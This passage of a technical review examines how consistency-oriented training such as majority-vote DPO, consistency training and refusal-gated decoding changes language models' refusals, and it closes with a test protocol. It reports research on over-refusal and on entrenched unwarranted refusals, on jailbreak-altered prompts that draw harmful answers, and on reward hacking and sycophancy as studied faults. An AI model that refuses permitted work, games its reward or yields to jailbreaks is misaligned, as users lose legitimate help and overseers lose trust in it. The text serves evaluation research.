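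The first round of training improved the model's accuracy under both greedy decoding and majority voting. In the second round, greedy accuracy kept rising while majority-vote accuracy fell slightly, so the training was mostly making the model's single replies more consistent with its majority answers rather than teaching it more.

Test accuracy depends on how large a majority is required. On MATH, raising the required share of votes from 10% to 50% cut the number of pairs from 6,700 to 1,800 but raised test accuracy from 15.4% to 17.4%. At 70%, fewer than 700 pairs remained and accuracy fell to 14.8%. Removing the weights also lowered the GSM8K score by 2.5 points in the first round. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports a pattern that explains why small majorities make poor training data. In a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the chance that the most common answer was correct fell almost linearly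 as its vote count fell.

Prasad and colleagues did not study refusals, and their argument for voting doesn't apply to them. Wrong dates split the vote because they differ from one another, but refusals add up if they all count as one answer. With four refusals, three correct answers and three different wrong ones, refusal would win the vote, although a threshold of half the votes would exclude that question.

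### Agreement between facts in a long answer

In *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) compared biographies sentence by sentence, because two biographies never match as a whole. They sampled 30 replies to each question, treated every sentence as one fact, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. A reply gained one point for each sentence whose group had at least two members and lost one point for each other sentence. They used the highest-scoring reply as the chosen response for DPO and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response.

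The table compares each model before and after training. An automatic checker judged the claims against Wikipedia.

| Model | Test | Claims that were true | Claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | LongFact | 79.8% → 82.1% | 121 → 144 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | BioGen (biographies) | 55.9% → 58.0% | 61 → 68 |
| Phi-3 Mini | LongFact | 78.0% → 84.6% | 90 → 71 |
| Phi-3 Mini | BioGen (biographies) | 41.7% → 51.8% | 88 → 67 |

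All the training questions came from LongFact, so the gains on BioGen show that the effect carried over to another source. Llama became more accurate and wrote more, while Phi-3 gained more in accuracy but wrote shorter replies. Multiplying the two columns suggests that Phi-3's true claims per reply fell from about 70 to 60 on LongFact and from about 37 to 35 on BioGen. The team thinks this is because Phi-3's samples agreed less, so short replies were preferred because they avoided penalties.

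The same scoring could favour refusals. A one-sentence refusal scores −1 at worst, while a ten-sentence reply with four shared facts and six unshared ones scores −2. The experiment did not count refusals, so it is unknown whether this happened.

### One reply for several wordings

Consistency training aims to make a model respond the same way to different wordings of a request. In the Google DeepMind paper *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues started with harmful requests that a model refused when they were worded plainly but answered when someone had altered the prompt. One version of the method samples the model's reply to the plain request, then uses SFT to train the model to give that reply to the altered one. Another trains the model so that its internal activations on the two prompts match.

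For comparison, the team ran DPO on the altered prompts, using the reply to the plain request as the chosen response and the reply to the altered request as the rejected one. Each figure below is an average over two test sets. The harmless requests looked harmful. Gemini ran with its reasoning mode off.

| Model | Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
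| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 57.5% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DPO | 5.8% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Matching replies | 5.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Matching activations | 38.1% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 66.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | DPO | 9.9% | 18.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Matching replies | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Matching activations | 47.5% | 2.9% |

On Gemini, DPO and reply matching gave nearly the same results. On Gemma 3 27B, DPO blocked more harmful requests but refused about twice as many harmless ones. DPO also refused slightly more harmless requests than reply matching on three other Gemma models, but the gaps were only 0.4 to 3.5 points on 191 harmless prompts and could easily be due to chance.

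The models refused harmful requests more accurately because the team had kept only examples where the plain request already drew a refusal. Both DPO and reply matching made the models less accurate on harmless requests. Every example trained the models to refuse, as with the all-harmful mixtures described earlier. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would help, and note that milder settings did less damage.

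In a post about the work, Irpan and colleagues suggest that alignment may sometimes be a matter of "saying the same thing across situations" rather than finding the right response. This approach works only if the model's reply to the plain prompt is good. They acknowledge in the paper that the method could make a model consistently unsafe. By the same logic, a model that wrongly refuses a plain harmless request would learn to refuse it in every wording. They did not test whether a model responds consistently when sampled repeatedly on the same prompt.

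### Fixing the decision before sampling

Developers can also make refusals steadier without training. Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding, which begins a reply greedily and compares its opening with a list of that model's refusal openings. If the text stops matching, the software discards it and samples a reply at the chosen temperature. Otherwise, the user gets the greedy refusal.

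At temperature 2.0, this raised the share of greedy refusals that remained refusals under sampling from 91.9% to 98.3%, averaged over seven models. The effect is easier to see with ten samples per prompt. The table gives the range across models for the share of greedily refused prompts that got at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal.

| Temperature | Ordinary sampling | Refusal-gated decoding |
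|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.2–17.2% | 1.3–9.6% |
| 2.0 | 14.5–38.2% | 1.5–11.9% |

The check added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time for prompts the model did not refuse under greedy decoding. A variant that reads the model's internal activations added at most 0.5%. Most of the remaining failures come from refusals that begin with unusual words that are not on the list.

The gate preserves mistaken refusals as well as justified ones. At temperature 2.0, the two variants refused 0.4 to 10.9 percentage points more of the prompts they should have refused, depending on the model and test set, and answered 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points fewer of those they should have answered. Howard and colleagues say they are not trying to change which prompts a model refuses.

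The gate loses answers because it changes sampling only when greedy decoding refuses a question, and then it pushes the chance of refusal towards 100%. When greedy decoding answers, sampling continues as before and still produces occasional refusals. The gate can therefore raise the refusals for a question from six in ten to ten in ten, but it cannot lower them from four in ten to zero.

Greedy decoding might even make a model consistently refuse a request that it would not refuse in most samples. Refusals tend to start with similar words. For example, 87 of the 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to one set of harmful requests under greedy decoding began "I'm sorry, but I". Answers start in many different ways, so the most likely first words can be those of a refusal even when the model is more likely to answer overall.

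### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a model can answer a question correctly but refuses in seven of ten samples, and a developer applies the voting method, counting all refusals as one answer. Refusal gets seven votes to three, passes the threshold, and becomes the chosen response with a weight of 0.4. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the odds of refusal by ten.

| Stage | Refuses | Answers correctly | Two samples make the same choice | At least one answer in three tries |
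|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 30% | 58% | 66% |
| After round 1 | 96% | 4% | 92% | 12% |
| After round 2 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 99% | 1% |

The training has succeeded by any measure of agreement, but it has turned an uneven refusal into a consistent one. This error is also hard to undo, because after the first round there is a 66% chance that ten new samples will all be refusals, which leaves no correct answer to learn from.

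Leaving refusals out of the vote would have selected the right answer to this question, since all three answers were correct. But it would do harm where the seven refusals were justified and the three answers shared the same mistake. The vote counts would be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires checking the answers against a known correct one. When Prasad and colleagues built pairs from the known answers to GSM8K's training problems, and used votes only for the rest, greedy accuracy reached 66.6% instead of 63.9%.

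Research on reinforcement learning that rewards the majority answer points to the same danger, though it does not involve DPO. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

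Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, show that when two answers start nearly level, noise in the first few batches of samples determines which one wins. In one of their simulations, the answer that started second won 30% of the time. In their multiple-choice experiments, further training on 1,792 questions whose answers had already settled changed none of those answers.

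If refusals behave in the same way, a model that refuses each of two similar questions about half the time could end up always refusing one and always answering the other. It would then be consistent each time it was asked the same question, but would treat the two similar questions differently.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in majority rewards across a batch of questions have a shared component. If they don't, they largely cancel, and training still moves in roughly the right direction. Such cancellation seems unlikely for refusals, because unwarranted refusals all push the model towards refusing, whereas wrong answers to different mathematics problems have little in common.

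### Evidence that consistency can entrench faults

At the UK AI Security Institute, Africa and Mani (2026) tested the broader worry in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults, producing 108 faulty models. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training and counted how often the fault became rarer.

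| Fault | Runs in which it became rarer |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad examples) | 72% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% |
| Spurious correlations (relying on misleading cues) | 50% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) | 25% |

As a control, Africa and Mani retrained models on their own greedy replies, with no selection. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment still became rarer in most runs, and sycophancy barely changed. Much of the benefit therefore came from the retraining, while choosing or revising the replies made sycophancy worse. That increase was close to zero in the Llama models that had already been instruction-tuned.

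Their explanation is that consistency training weakens faults that vary from sample to sample and strengthens those that take a stable form. Sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. Refusals look more like the sycophantic replies because they have stock openings, which suggests that consistency training would entrench unwarranted refusals. This is an extrapolation, since none of the four faults was over-refusal.

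After consistency training, however, the models became less likely to refuse harmful requests. Their average score on StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with such requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Some of this rise might have occurred with any further fine-tuning.

### A test protocol

To tell whether a method made refusals more accurate or only more uniform, a developer needs to compare the model's responses to each question before and after training.

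1. **Keep the model from just before DPO as the baseline.** A comparison with the pretrained model would mix in the effects of SFT. Train with several random seeds, and include a control that retrains the baseline on its own replies without selecting among them.
2. **Use held-out questions of several kinds.** The set needs factual questions with known answers, unanswerable questions, harmful requests and harmless requests that look harmful. Some should come from a different source than the training data.
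3. **Draw at least ten samples per question, and preferably twenty, at the temperature users will get.** Larsen found three enough to identify Llama 3.1 8B's majority label at low temperature, but estimating a refusal rate takes more. A question that the model refuses 10% of the time shows no refusals in 35% of ten-sample tests and in 12% of twenty-sample tests.
4. **Label each reply as a refusal, a correct answer or a wrong answer, and have people check some of the labels.** In a check of 50 replies by Howard and colleagues, their panel of judging models disagreed with the human majority on five, and all five were replies that the panel had wrongly called refusals.
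5. **Report the refusal rate, the accuracy of the answers and the agreement between answers separately.** Then compare each question with itself.

The last step matters because all four changes below raise the chance from 58% to 100% that two samples agree on whether to refuse.

| Twenty samples before DPO | Twenty samples after DPO | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 14 refusals, 6 correct answers | 20 refusals | Lost a correct answer |
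| 14 refusals, 6 correct answers | 20 correct answers | Removed an over-refusal |
| 14 refusals, 6 wrong answers | 20 refusals | Removed a false answer |
| 14 refusals, 6 wrong answers | 20 wrong answers | Entrenched a false answer |

Some questions will appear to change by chance alone. The developer can measure how many by sampling the baseline twice and comparing the two batches in the same way. Only changes beyond that number are evidence that training had an effect.
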